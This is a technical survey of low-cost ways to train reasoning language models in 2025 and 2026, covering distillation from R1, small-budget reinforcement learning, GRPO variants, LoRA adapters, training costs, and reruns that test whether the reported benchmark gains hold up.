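NovaSky had shown how cheap the method could be before R1 was released. It used QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, as the teacher and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, as the student. The team collected 17,000 verified examples, mostly maths with some programming and a little science, and trained the student on them for 19 hours on eight H100s. This final training run cost about $450 at rental prices, excluding the cost of the teacher's traces, the rewriting and the earlier experiments.

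The student's AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. NovaSky announced that the model was on a par with o1-preview, which scored 40.0%. But on GPQA Diamond, o1-preview scored 75.2% and Sky-T1 only 56.8%, so the claim holds for maths and programming but not for science. The AIME lead may also be only one question. Every AIME score in the announcement is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which is consistent with each model answering each of the 30 questions once, and if so, Sky-T1 got one more right than o1-preview. The team also reports that adding programming examples to an early version cut its AIME score from 43.3% to 36.7%, and suggests that maths and code need different styles of reasoning. That may be right, but a drop of two questions is weak evidence for it.

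After January 2025, most projects switched to R1 as the teacher. OpenThoughts built a dataset of 114,000 examples, Synthetic-1 built one of 894,000, and AM built one of 1.4 million. The table below compares the projects. All the scores are self-reported, and Zhang and colleagues collected most of them. The projects did not all test in the same way, so small differences between scores mean little. The s1 row is for s1K-1.1, the version of the dataset that uses R1's traces. A dash means the comparison has no score for that exam.

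| Project | Teacher | Starting model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | R1 and others | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | 57.1 | 44.5 |
| s1 | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16,700 | 63.3 | – |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 | 43.3 | – |
| Light-R1 | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 76,000, then 3,600 | 73.0 | 64.3 |
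| OpenThoughts | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 114,000 | 68.0 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek | R1 (Dev2) | Qwen2.5-32B base | 800,000 | 72.6 | – |
| AM | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B base | 1.4 million | 72.7 | – |
| Bespoke-Stratos | R1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16,700 | 20.0 | – |
| OpenThoughts | R1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 114,000 | 31.3 | 23.3 |
| Synthetic-1 | R1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 894,000 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| Open-R1, February 2025 | R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 94,000 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
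| Open-R1, May 2025 | R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000 | 52.7 | – |
| DeepSeek | R1 (Dev2) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 800,000 | 55.5 | – |

Sky-T1, a 32-billion-parameter student, cost about 2.6 cents per example to train. At that rate, training on 1,000 examples would cost under $30, on OpenThoughts' 114,000 about $3,000, and on AM's 1.4 million about $37,000. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because the projects used traces of different lengths and made different numbers of passes over them.

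The choice of teacher seems to matter a great deal. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos used the same starting model and almost the same number of examples, yet Bespoke-Stratos scored 20 points higher. This is probably mostly because Sky-T1 learned from QwQ-32B-Preview, which scores 50.0% on AIME 2024, while Bespoke-Stratos learned from R1, which scores 79.8%. NovaSky's rewriting of the traces may also have lowered Sky-T1's score. On this evidence, any group that repeats an old recipe with a newly released, better teacher gets a better student at no extra training cost.

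### How many examples are enough

LIMO and s1 present their results as evidence that a small, well-chosen dataset is enough. LIMO prioritised quality over volume, selecting solutions that were clearly organised, explained their steps and checked their results often. OpenThoughts and AM instead collected as much verified material as they could.

The two sides disagree less than it appears, because a few hundred examples are enough for most of the improvement and more examples do add to it. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 16.7% on AIME 2024 in NovaSky's test. Training on LIMO's 817 examples raised that to 57.1%, a gain of 40 points. OpenThoughts used 140 times as many examples and gained another 11 points. Adding examples eventually stops helping, at least for a model of this size. Light-R1 scored 73.0% with about 80,000 examples, DeepSeek 72.6% with ten times as many, and AM 72.7% with 1.4 million.

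The advantage of having 114 times as many examples disappeared on AIME 2025, where OpenThoughts' model scored 49.3% and s1 scored 50.0%. On MATH-500, OpenThoughts' model scored 90.6%, below s1 at 94.4% and LIMO at 94.8%, even though some OpenThoughts training questions overlap with the test. Light-R1 did much better than all three on AIME 2025 with fewer examples than OpenThoughts. It had filtered hard for difficulty and added a second stage of training on about 3,000 problems that DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model usually got wrong. How a developer chooses the problems evidently matters at least as much as how many there are.

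The most likely reason that 817 examples were enough is that the starting model already knew most of the mathematics. A model can learn the standard methods of competition maths in pretraining and still answer briefly, without checking anything, because most of the solutions in its training data are brief. Such a model only has to learn to work at length and check its answers, and a few hundred demonstrations may be enough to teach it that. In frontier assessments, this is called elicitation. A weaker model has to learn the methods too, so it needs many more examples. If this explanation is right, small datasets should work well on strong models and badly on weak ones, and extra data should help weak models more.

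The results mostly fit. NovaSky got its full AIME score with 3,000 to 4,000 maths problems on the 32-billion-parameter model, but its 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved only modestly and often repeated themselves. Going from Bespoke-Stratos's 16,700 examples to OpenThoughts' 114,000 added about 5 points for the 32-billion-parameter student and 11 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The clearest comparison is between two 7-billion-parameter models. Synthetic-1 trained a general one on 894,000 examples and got 30.0%, while DeepSeek trained one specialised in maths on 800,000 and got 55.5%. The datasets also differ, but a 25-point gap is hard to explain without the difference in starting models. The large gain from DeepSeek's cold start also fits, since it used only a few thousand examples on a very large base model.

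This is still some way from proof. A proper test would use one teacher and one pool of problems, and train several starting models on increasingly large samples from that pool. The projects in the table differed in teacher, problems, starting model and training settings all at once. LIMO and s1 started from an "Instruct" model, which Alibaba had already post-trained to answer questions, whereas DeepSeek and AM used the base version for their 32-billion-parameter students. Zhang and colleagues cite a study which found that Instruct models learn more efficiently from traces than base models do. LIMO's count of 817 examples also leaves out the examples Alibaba had already used, much as a last-run cost leaves out earlier work.

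The dispute does not matter much for the spread of reasoning ability, because training on even the largest of these datasets costs tens of thousands of dollars, which a small company can afford. A strong starting model and a strong teacher are hard to make, but by the end of January 2025 anyone could download both.

### What Open-R1 replicated

Hugging Face aimed for a fully open reproduction of R1, a more demanding goal than those of the other projects, and divided the work into three steps. The first was to reproduce DeepSeek's distilled models by building an open dataset of R1's traces, since DeepSeek had not released its own. The second was to reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which would probably need large new datasets of problems. The third was to train a base model into a finished reasoning model in several stages, as DeepSeek had done with R1.

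In February 2025 the company overstated its results when it announced that models trained on its first maths dataset matched DeepSeek's distilled ones. Zhang and colleagues list an AIME 2024 score of 36.7% for its 7-billion-parameter model, while the company's own test of DeepSeek's model of the same size gave about 51%.

On 26 May, Hugging Face released 350,000 verified traces in maths, programming and science, along with a model trained on them that roughly matched DeepSeek's, and declared step 1 complete. In Hugging Face's tests, the new model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's, and 52.8% on GPQA Diamond, against 52.4%. It was 2 points ahead on LiveCodeBench and 4.5 points behind on MATH-500. This is a good replication of a 7-billion-parameter student, four months after the original, with the data and training code public. It still depended on R1 to generate all the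 traces, so it does not replicate R1 itself.

As part of the project, Hugging Face released 100,000 of R1's solutions to about 10,000 competitive programming problems in March 2025. It reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on them beat R1 on a new test made from very hard olympiad problems. Hugging Face designed both the test and the training data, so the result calls for some caution. But it suggests that a model trained on a narrow enough field can outperform its teacher in that field, and so the teacher's general scores do not set a firm limit on what its students can do there.

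Steps 2 and 3 remain unfinished. In May 2026 the repository's front page still described the project as a work in progress, and its latest news item was the May 2025 announcement. Ecosyste.ms' *Fully open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1*, an entry in an index of research software, also suggests that work has stopped or slowed, though its data was several months old. The repository does include a working GRPO script, and other groups began using that algorithm on small models within weeks of R1's release.

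## Reinforcement learning on small budgets

In DeepSeek's test, reinforcement learning had seemed a less efficient way to improve a small model than training it on R1's traces. Small groups made reinforcement learning affordable by choosing narrower tasks and smaller models, and most started from a model that could already reason.

### A number puzzle and 8,000 maths problems

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the R1-Zero recipe to Countdown, a number puzzle from a television game show, within four days of R1's release, by 24 January 2025. The model gets a few numbers and has to combine them into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Given 3, 8 and 25 and a target of 49, for example, it could answer 3 × 8 + 25. A program can generate as many puzzles as training needs and check each answer by evaluating the expression, so training needed neither a teacher nor a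 collection of problems. The published commands train a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on two GPUs.

Jiayi Pan, a Berkeley PhD student who led TinyZero, wrote on X that the group had reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game", and the group put the cost at under $30. Press coverage was less careful, and the Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* opens with a claim to have reproduced DeepSeek's chatbot. The training gave the model practice only at Countdown, which rewards trying combinations and checking sums. TinyZero was useful mainly as a demonstration of the method cheap enough for a student to repeat.

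On 25 January, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) published SimpleRL, which trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 problems from the MATH collection, with final answers but no worked solutions. The reward came from a rule that checked the model's answer. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, only five more correct answers, but its score on MATH-500 rose from 52.4% to 77.2%, or 124 more correct answers.

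The group also trained the same base model by SFT on the same 8,000 problems, and its AIME score fell to 3.3%. LIMO and s1 made large gains from SFT on far fewer examples, but they used long traces from a reasoning model. MATH's solutions are short and written by people, which is probably why training on them did not help.

Zeng and colleagues did many of their experiments before R1 came out and arrived at a similar method independently. The main difference was that they used PPO instead of GRPO. So DeepSeek's paper sped up the spread of the method, but at least one university group would have had it anyway.

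### DeepScaleR

The best-documented of the early projects is DeepScaleR, which Luo, Tan and colleagues released in February 2025. They started from the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5 billion parameters, and raised its AIME 2024 score from 28.8% to 43.1%, compared with 40.0% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The run took 3,800 GPU-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and cost about $4,500.

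The training data came from AIME papers from 1984 to 2023, earlier rounds of the same competition, and two public collections. The group used a Google model to extract answers from official solutions, removed near-duplicates, checked for overlap with the test questions, and dropped problems whose answers a simple program could not mark. This left about 40,000 problems. According to FriendliAI's *DeepScaleR Overview*, a copy of the model's official description, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or badly formatted one.

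Most of the cost of this kind of training comes from generating the attempts. The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, limits how long an attempt can be. DeepScaleR started with a window of about 8,000 tokens and lengthened it twice.

| Training steps | Context window | Attempts per step | A100s | AIME 2024 score over the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,040 | 8K | 1,024 | 8 | 22.9% to 33% |
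| 1,040 to 1,520 | 16K | 2,048 | 32 | 33% to 43% |
| From 1,520 | 24K | 2,048 | 32 | 38% to 43% |

The first stage covered about 1.06 million attempts, or at most 8.7 billion generated tokens with an 8K window. A 24K window from the start would have raised that maximum to 26 billion. Short windows also reduce idle GPU time, because a simple training program must finish the longest attempt in a batch before moving on.

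The short window would be a false economy if it cut off good reasoning. But many of the starting model's long answers were repetitive and got nowhere, so the limit mostly removed waste. An attempt that ran out of room before giving an answer scored 0, which taught the model to be brief. The limit did have a price at first, and this is probably why the model starts at 22.9% in the table and not at 28.8%. Once the model had learned to use 8K tokens well, the group gave it more room for harder problems. (The last two rows don't fit together, since the second stage ends at 43% and the third starts at 38%, so it is unclear how much the 24K stage added.)

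Luo and colleagues estimate that copying DeepSeek's settings, allowing at least 32K tokens per attempt and running about 8,000 steps, would have taken 70,000 A100 hours even for a model this small. Their own run, DeepScaleR, took about one-eighteenth of that. Shorter attempts account for only part of the saving, because DeepScaleR needed about 1,700 steps, which alone would cut the GPU hours almost fivefold.

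DeepScaleR could stop training so early largely because its starting model had already learned to reason from R1. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 6.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base model that DeepSeek had distilled R1 into. Distillation therefore added 22 points, and DeepScaleR's reinforcement learning added another 14. The $4,500 paid only for those 14 points. Anyone who just wanted a better small model could have downloaded DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, which scored 55.5%, for free. DeepScaleR showed that reinforcement learning can add a good deal to a distilled model, as DeepSeek had expected, at a price a university group can afford.

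### Open-RS and the $42 run

Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, started from the same distilled model and limited training to 24 hours on four A40s, which are cheaper than A100s. They called the resulting models Open-RS. Each run cost about $42.

Dang and Ngo's first run used 18,615 hard problems and a limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt. Accuracy on a 40-question set from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) rose from 63% to 70% within 100 steps. After 200 steps it had fallen below 60%, and the model was producing unreadable text and switching to other languages. The second run used 7,000 problems, including some easy ones, and AMC accuracy reached 80% before a similar decline. The third run changed the reward so that short correct answers scored higher than long ones. This controlled answer length better, but the model still started to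 mix languages after 200 steps.

Dang and Ngo released an early checkpoint from each of three runs, saved after 50 or 100 steps. The third run's checkpoint scored 46.7% on AIME 2024, ahead of DeepScaleR, while the other two scored 30.0%. On AMC, the second run's checkpoint did best of the three. Such differences on tests of 30 or 40 questions are mostly noise, so the average over five tests is a better guide. That average was 48.9% for the starting model, 53.0% to 56.3% for the checkpoints, and 57.0% for DeepScaleR. The checkpoints achieved most of DeepScaleR's gain for about 1% of its cost, but only because they were saved before the training broke down.

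| Project | Starting model | Problems | Hardware | Cost | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 | 24 A100s, 36 hours | $1,633 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| STILL-3 | R1-distilled 1.5B | 30,000 | 8 A100s, 150 hours | $2,268 | 28.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-distilled 1.5B | 40,000 | 8 to 32 A100s | $4,500 | 28.8 | 43.1 |
| Open-RS (third run) | R1-distilled 1.5B | 7,000 | 4 A40s, 24 hours | $42 | 28.8 | 46.7 |

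These costs are approximate. The figures for SimpleRL and for STILL-3, a similar project at a Chinese university, are Dang and Ngo's estimates. They also put DeepScaleR at $3,629 by assuming 1,920 GPU hours, but its developers report about 3,800, which would cost about $7,200 at the same hourly price. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes its STILL-3 figure from Dang and Ngo's table, after finding no hardware details in the original paper. An error of a factor of two hardly matters here, because a small company or a university department could afford any of these sums.

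### Repairs to the algorithm

As more groups used GRPO, they found faults in it, some of which lie in the details of the calculation. The formula for R1 treats an attempt as a single unit, but many training programs calculate the ratio ρ separately for each token and then divide an attempt's total by its length.

DAPO, which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, changed the clipping range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, training stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% higher than when the model wrote the attempt. A token that started at 1% can therefore rise only to 1.2%, while one that started at 90% can reach 100%. Rare tokens, such as a "wait" that leads to a correction, spread slowly, and the model's attempts become more alike. Attempts that are all alike tend to get the same reward, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. DAPO raised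 the upper limit to 28% and kept the lower limit unchanged. DeepSeek's unusually large ε of 10 had a similar effect.

DAPO also dealt with problems that give no signal because the model's attempts are all right or all wrong. As the model improves, it always solves more of the problems in each batch, which leaves fewer useful ones and makes the updates noisier. DAPO drops all problems that give no signal and keeps sampling until the batch is full of ones with mixed results. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter base model to 47% on AIME 2024. DAPO started from the same base model and reached 50% in half as many steps, though DeepSeek had scored far higher with that model by distillation.

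Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", came out the same month from a group at Sea AI Lab in Singapore. It removes two divisions from the GRPO formula.

One is the division of each attempt's advantage by its length. Suppose two wrong attempts of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.58. The division penalises each token of the long attempt a tenth as much as each token of the short one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and among correct answers it favours short ones. A model can learn to write longer and longer wrong answers without reasoning any better, so growing traces alone don't show progress.

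The other is the division by the standard deviation, which is small when a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. GRPO therefore gives more weight to very easy and very hard problems than it would without the division. If a problem's weight is the sum of the absolute values of its advantages, then with eight attempts per problem, a problem the model solved once gets 66% as much weight as one it solved four times. Without the division, it would get 44%.

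Xu and colleagues, a team at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo, kept the division but added a weight that works against it:

w = exp(−λD), where D = p log(p/0.5) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.5)

p is the share of correct attempts, and λ sets the strength of the effect. D is zero when the model solves a problem half the time and grows as p moves towards 0 or 1. If λ = 1, a problem solved once in eight attempts gets a weight of 0.73, which reduces GRPO's 66% to 48%, close to the figure for Dr. GRPO.

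Open-Reasoner-Zero, another open project from early 2025, trained base models with ordinary PPO instead of GRPO. It used no penalty for moving away from a reference model, and its scores still rose steadily. It set PPO's two discounting parameters to 1, so a token's advantage is the final reward minus what the value model expected at that point. The value model takes extra memory, but exactly how much this added to the cost of training is unknown because, as *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* points out, the project did not report its training times. Together, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL show that GRPO is convenient but the method does not depend on it.

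A later fault comes from the software. To save time, most groups generate attempts with one program and update the model with another, but the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *VibeThinker-3B* that this mismatch grew as generation programs became faster and could make training collapse, so they updated the model only on attempts from its current version.

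### What lowered the cost of entry

The early groups had to put much of their software together themselves, though they could build on existing code. Pan and colleagues built TinyZero on an open library called veRL, and Dang and Ngo adapted Hugging Face's code from Open-R1. Newcomers now have less to put together. NVIDIA's *GRPO on DeepScaler*, a guide to the company's own open library, comes with settings that closely match DeepScaleR's three stages.

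Projects reuse datasets in the same way. Open-RS's later runs used 7,000 problems, 4,000 from DeepScaleR's collection and 3,000 from the s1 project's.

Newer libraries also waste less GPU time. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes prime-rl, a library that Prime Intellect released for anyone to use. Some GPUs generate attempts while others update the model. A new attempt starts as soon as one ends, so no GPU sits idle waiting for the slowest attempt to finish. The generating GPUs receive each update as soon as it is ready, even in the middle of an attempt, and prime-rl discards any attempt that too many versions of the model have contributed to.

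#### Low-rank adapters

Memory used to be a harder limit than computing time. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, and the GPUs must also store a gradient and running averages for each one, often at high precision. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many GPUs as running the model.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. For each matrix of parameters W, the model uses

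W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, α is a fixed scaling factor, and r, the rank, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries. At rank 1, B and A together have 8,192. Training then needs only slightly more hardware than running the model does.

Thinking Machines Lab found that even a rank-1 adapter did as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on maths problems, although such small adapters learn less from large SFT datasets. The lab attributes this to how little information reinforcement learning supplies. In SFT every token of an example teaches something, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. One of the lab's experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits at most, and a rank-1 adapter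 for its 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters to store them. By the same reasoning, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, and the lab predicts that an adapter could reproduce that result too. This prediction extrapolates from experiments on 8-billion-parameter models. The argument also shows only that an adapter has enough capacity, so experiments are needed to show that training uses it well.

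LoRA reduces computation less than it reduces memory use. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the lab's results with open software, LoRA needs about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning.

In April 2025, Tina, a project at the University of Southern California, trained low-rank adapters for the same R1-distilled model as DeepScaleR and Open-RS, and reported 43% on AIME 2024 for about $9. By 2026 researchers were using the technique on much larger models. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes GRPO with rank-32 adapters on a model with 30 billion parameters, using prime-rl and one machine with eight H100s.

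#### Rented training

Groups no longer have to manage the GPUs themselves. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab introduced Tinker, a service that lets customers run their own training methods on the lab's machines. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, connects Tinker to the research on LoRA, arguing that adapters are good enough for most companies, so the lab sells an easy way to train them. Adapters also suit a shared service because one copy of a large model can serve many customers, each with their own small adapter.

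*RLPE* (2026) used five Nvidia B200 chips, rented from the cloud company Fireworks AI, to train a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for another model. A run of 50 steps took 9 to 14 hours, or 45 to 70 GPU hours. At $5 per GPU hour, a round number chosen for illustration, a run would cost $225 to $350.

### VibeThinker and INTELLECT-3

Sina Weibo's VibeThinker-1.5B, released in November 2025, starts from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model that DeepSeek used for its smallest distilled model. It scores 80.3% on AIME 2024, just above R1's 79.8%. Xu and colleagues report that training took 3,900 GPU-hours on H800s, or $7,800 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour.

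The team designed its distillation to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. During SFT it regularly tested the model on algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, kept the checkpoint with the highest pass@k for each subject, and then averaged the four checkpoints' parameters. A model with a high pass@k solves a wide range of problems at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then make those successes common. The team ran reinforcement learning with a 16K window, then a 32K window, and finally on programming problems.

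The $7,800 covers both SFT and reinforcement learning, so it includes more of the training than DeepScaleR's $4,500. It still covers only the cost of the final run. The scores before and after the whole process also don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

VibeThinker-3B, built on a 3-billion-parameter coding model, followed in June 2026. The costs in the table are for post-training only, and a dash means the cost is unknown. DeepScaleR's GPQA Diamond score comes from Xu and colleagues' report on VibeThinker-1.5B and is below the 25% expected from guessing.

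| Model | Released | Parameters | Cost | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | $294,000 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| DeepScaleR | February 2025 | 1.5 billion | $4,500 | 31.5 | 20.5 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | November 2025 | 1.5 billion | $7,800 | 74.4 | 46.7 |
| INTELLECT-3 | November 2025 | 106 billion | – | 88.0 | about 74 |
| VibeThinker-3B | June 2026 | 3 billion | – | 91.4 | 70.2 |

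Xu and colleagues conclude from these results that a small model can hold a great deal of reasoning skill but not much knowledge. They point out that VibeThinker-3B trails the best current models by about 20 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The comparison with R1 is more striking, because VibeThinker-3B came within about a point of R1 on that test within 17 months of R1's release, with less than 1% of its parameters. Lack of knowledge still limits small models, but the scores they can reach are rising fast.

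The team also found that DeepScaleR's main trick had stopped working. Lengthening the window in stages had helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but when the team tried it on the new one, the early short window damaged the model's ability to think at length, and later stages did not fully restore it. The team's explanation is that better SFT data had left little waste to remove, so the limit now cut off good reasoning. It used a 64K window from the start instead, which costs more. (*SIRI*, a method from 2025, takes yet another approach and alternates between tighter and looser limits during training.)

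To get shorter answers without a short window, the team added a later stage that moves reward from long correct answers to short ones. If three correct attempts have 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, their rewards change from 1 each to 1.2, 0.96 and 0.84. The total stays at 3, so training favors shorter correct answers without changing the gap between a wrong answer's reward and the group's average.

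INTELLECT-3 required a much larger budget. Senghaas and colleagues trained it on up to 512 H200s, which would cost about $25,000 a day even at $2 an hour each. They started from an open base model by the Chinese developer Z.ai instead of pretraining their own, and used SFT and reinforcement learning to reach 90.8% on AIME 2024. They released the model, the training problems and the software, which also runs on a single machine.

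### Beyond maths and code

Nearly all the cheap results are in mathematics and programming, where a program can mark the answers. The method also works in other fields where this is possible. Xu and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B on science questions with known answers and on instructions with checkable conditions, such as a required format or number of items. The model scored 93.4% on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, against 83.3% for R1. Senghaas and colleagues included logic puzzles, science and research tasks in INTELLECT-3's training, and *RLPE* used puzzles and planning problems. None of these figures isolates what reinforcement learning added outside maths and code, so the evidence is much weaker than for AIME.

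When no program can check the answer, a developer can write a rubric listing what a good answer should contain and have another model grade the attempts against it. VibeThinker-3B's last training stage did this for open-ended requests. *PrismaCoder* (2026) describes a larger example that used 32 H200s and a Google model as the judge, though its task is still programming. Running a judge on every attempt adds to the cost, and a judge can be fooled, as DeepSeek found with its neural scorers.

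The same limit applies to dangerous skills. A program can often check whether an attack on a computer system has worked, so a small group could in principle train a model for it much as it would for maths. Troubleshooting virology lab work has no such automatic check, so a small group would have to rely on distillation, a judge, or the model's existing knowledge.

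## Whether the cheap gains are real, and whether they are new abilities

The groups that trained these small models also tested them, mostly on AIME 2024 and under conditions they chose. A rise from 29% to 43% may mean that the training worked, but the model may also have been lucky on a few questions or have seen them before. Even if the training worked, it may only have made an existing ability more reliable. This matters to anyone who tests models for danger, because a good enough test could have found an existing ability before the training.

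### Noise on a 30-question exam

For a model with a 45% chance of solving each of AIME's 30 questions, the standard error of a single run's score is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 30) = 0.091

or about 9 points. Two equally good models could easily score 39% and 51%.

This formula assumes that all the questions are equally hard for the model. But a model solves some of them nearly every time and others never, so its score varies less between runs of the same exam than the formula predicts. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME 2024 ten times. It averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, compared with the 8.3 the formula would give. Averaging ten runs reduces this run-to-run error to about 1.5 points. More runs can't remove the error that comes from having only 30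 questions, since a different 30 might have been easier for the model.

Scores also depend on the testing conditions. In the group's tests of nine models, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices as it writes, moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random those choices are, also moved scores by up to 15 points. When the group ran the same models with the same settings on five computer clusters, one model's average score differed by up to 8 points between clusters.

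Published scores for the same model differ too. OpenAI's o1-preview scores 40.0% on AIME 2024 in DeepScaleR's results table and 44.6% in Open-RS's. DeepScaleR's score of 43.1% is between the two, so whether it beats o1-preview depends on which figure is used.

### Which gains survived a rerun

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested many of the published models on the same type of rented machine with the same software, choosing the best settings for each model. They ran each model on AIME ten times, and the figure after ± in the table is the standard deviation between runs. The reported scores are the developers' own, except for STILL-3's 32.5%, which comes from DeepScaleR's results table. STILL-3's developers had announced 39.3%.

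| Model | Training | AIME 2024, reported | AIME 2024, rerun | AIME 2025, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B | Starting point | 28.9 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS (third run) | Reinforcement learning | 46.7 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 32.5 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 43.1 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
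| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Starting point | – | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 |
| Bespoke-Stratos 7B | Distillation | 20.0 | 20.3 ± 4.3 | 18.0 ± 4.8 |
| OpenThoughts 7B | Distillation | 31.3 | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 |

Open-RS's $42 result disappeared in the reruns. Its third checkpoint did no better than the model it started from, and the other two did little better. A lucky run alone can't explain the reported 46.7%, which is almost four standard deviations above the rerun average. Different test settings or picking the best of many checkpoints may have contributed. DeepScaleR kept 8 points of its 14-point gain on AIME 2024 and gained another 8 on AIME 2025, which makes it the best evidence that a few thousand dollars of reinforcement learning can improve a distilled model.

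The distilled models' scores barely changed. Their gains are larger than DeepScaleR's in most cases and carry over to the 2025 exam.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds little to a distilled model. That is slightly too harsh, partly because they compare averages of ten runs with the spread of single runs. An average of ten runs is about a third as uncertain as a single run. With that smaller uncertainty, STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as chance. Its gain on AIME 2025, however, is under 2 points.

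Reinforcement learning on base models held up better, at least on the larger tests. Oat-Zero, the model that the Dr. GRPO group trained, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 64.3% to 79.4%. But Alibaba's Instruct version scored 82.9%, so the open recipe had not caught up with ordinary commercial post-training. Results on AIME were worse. Another project, LIMR, raised the same base model's score on the 2024 exam from 20.7% to 30.7%, but its score on the 2025 exam fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. The 2025 exam is harder, but that alone would not normally erase a 10-point gain. The group suspects overfitting, meaning developers adjusted their methods until the AIME 2024 score went up. Some of the 2024 questions may also have been in the model's training data.

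### Random rewards and memorised tests

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR's problems, changing only the reward rule between runs. The table shows how much each rule raised the MATH-500 score from 49.4%.

| An attempt earns the reward if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| it agrees with the model's most common answer among 64 | 27.1 |
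| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts some answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training Qwen models with random rewards, which carry no information about the right answer, produced much of the gain that correct rewards did. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones added 15.3. The effect was specific to Qwen. Random and wrong rewards did little for Meta's Llama models or for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and often lowered their scores.

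The revised version of the paper, from February 2026, attributes the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping. Without it, random pushes up and down should cancel out. Clipping cancels further pushes down once a token's probability falls below a lower limit, and further pushes up once it rises above an upper limit. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through two cases with the common setting ε = 0.2. A token that starts at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, and clipping tends to keep it between them. A token that starts at 85% has limits of 68% and 102%. Its probability can't reach the upper limit, so clipping only pushes it up. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write.

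For Qwen, that could be a useful habit or a memorised answer. Shao and colleagues favour the habit. Before training, 65% of the model's MATH-500 answers contained Python code, which the model wrote out as a way of reasoning but could not run. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. But the increase in code explains only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% would have raised the overall score by about 8 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.

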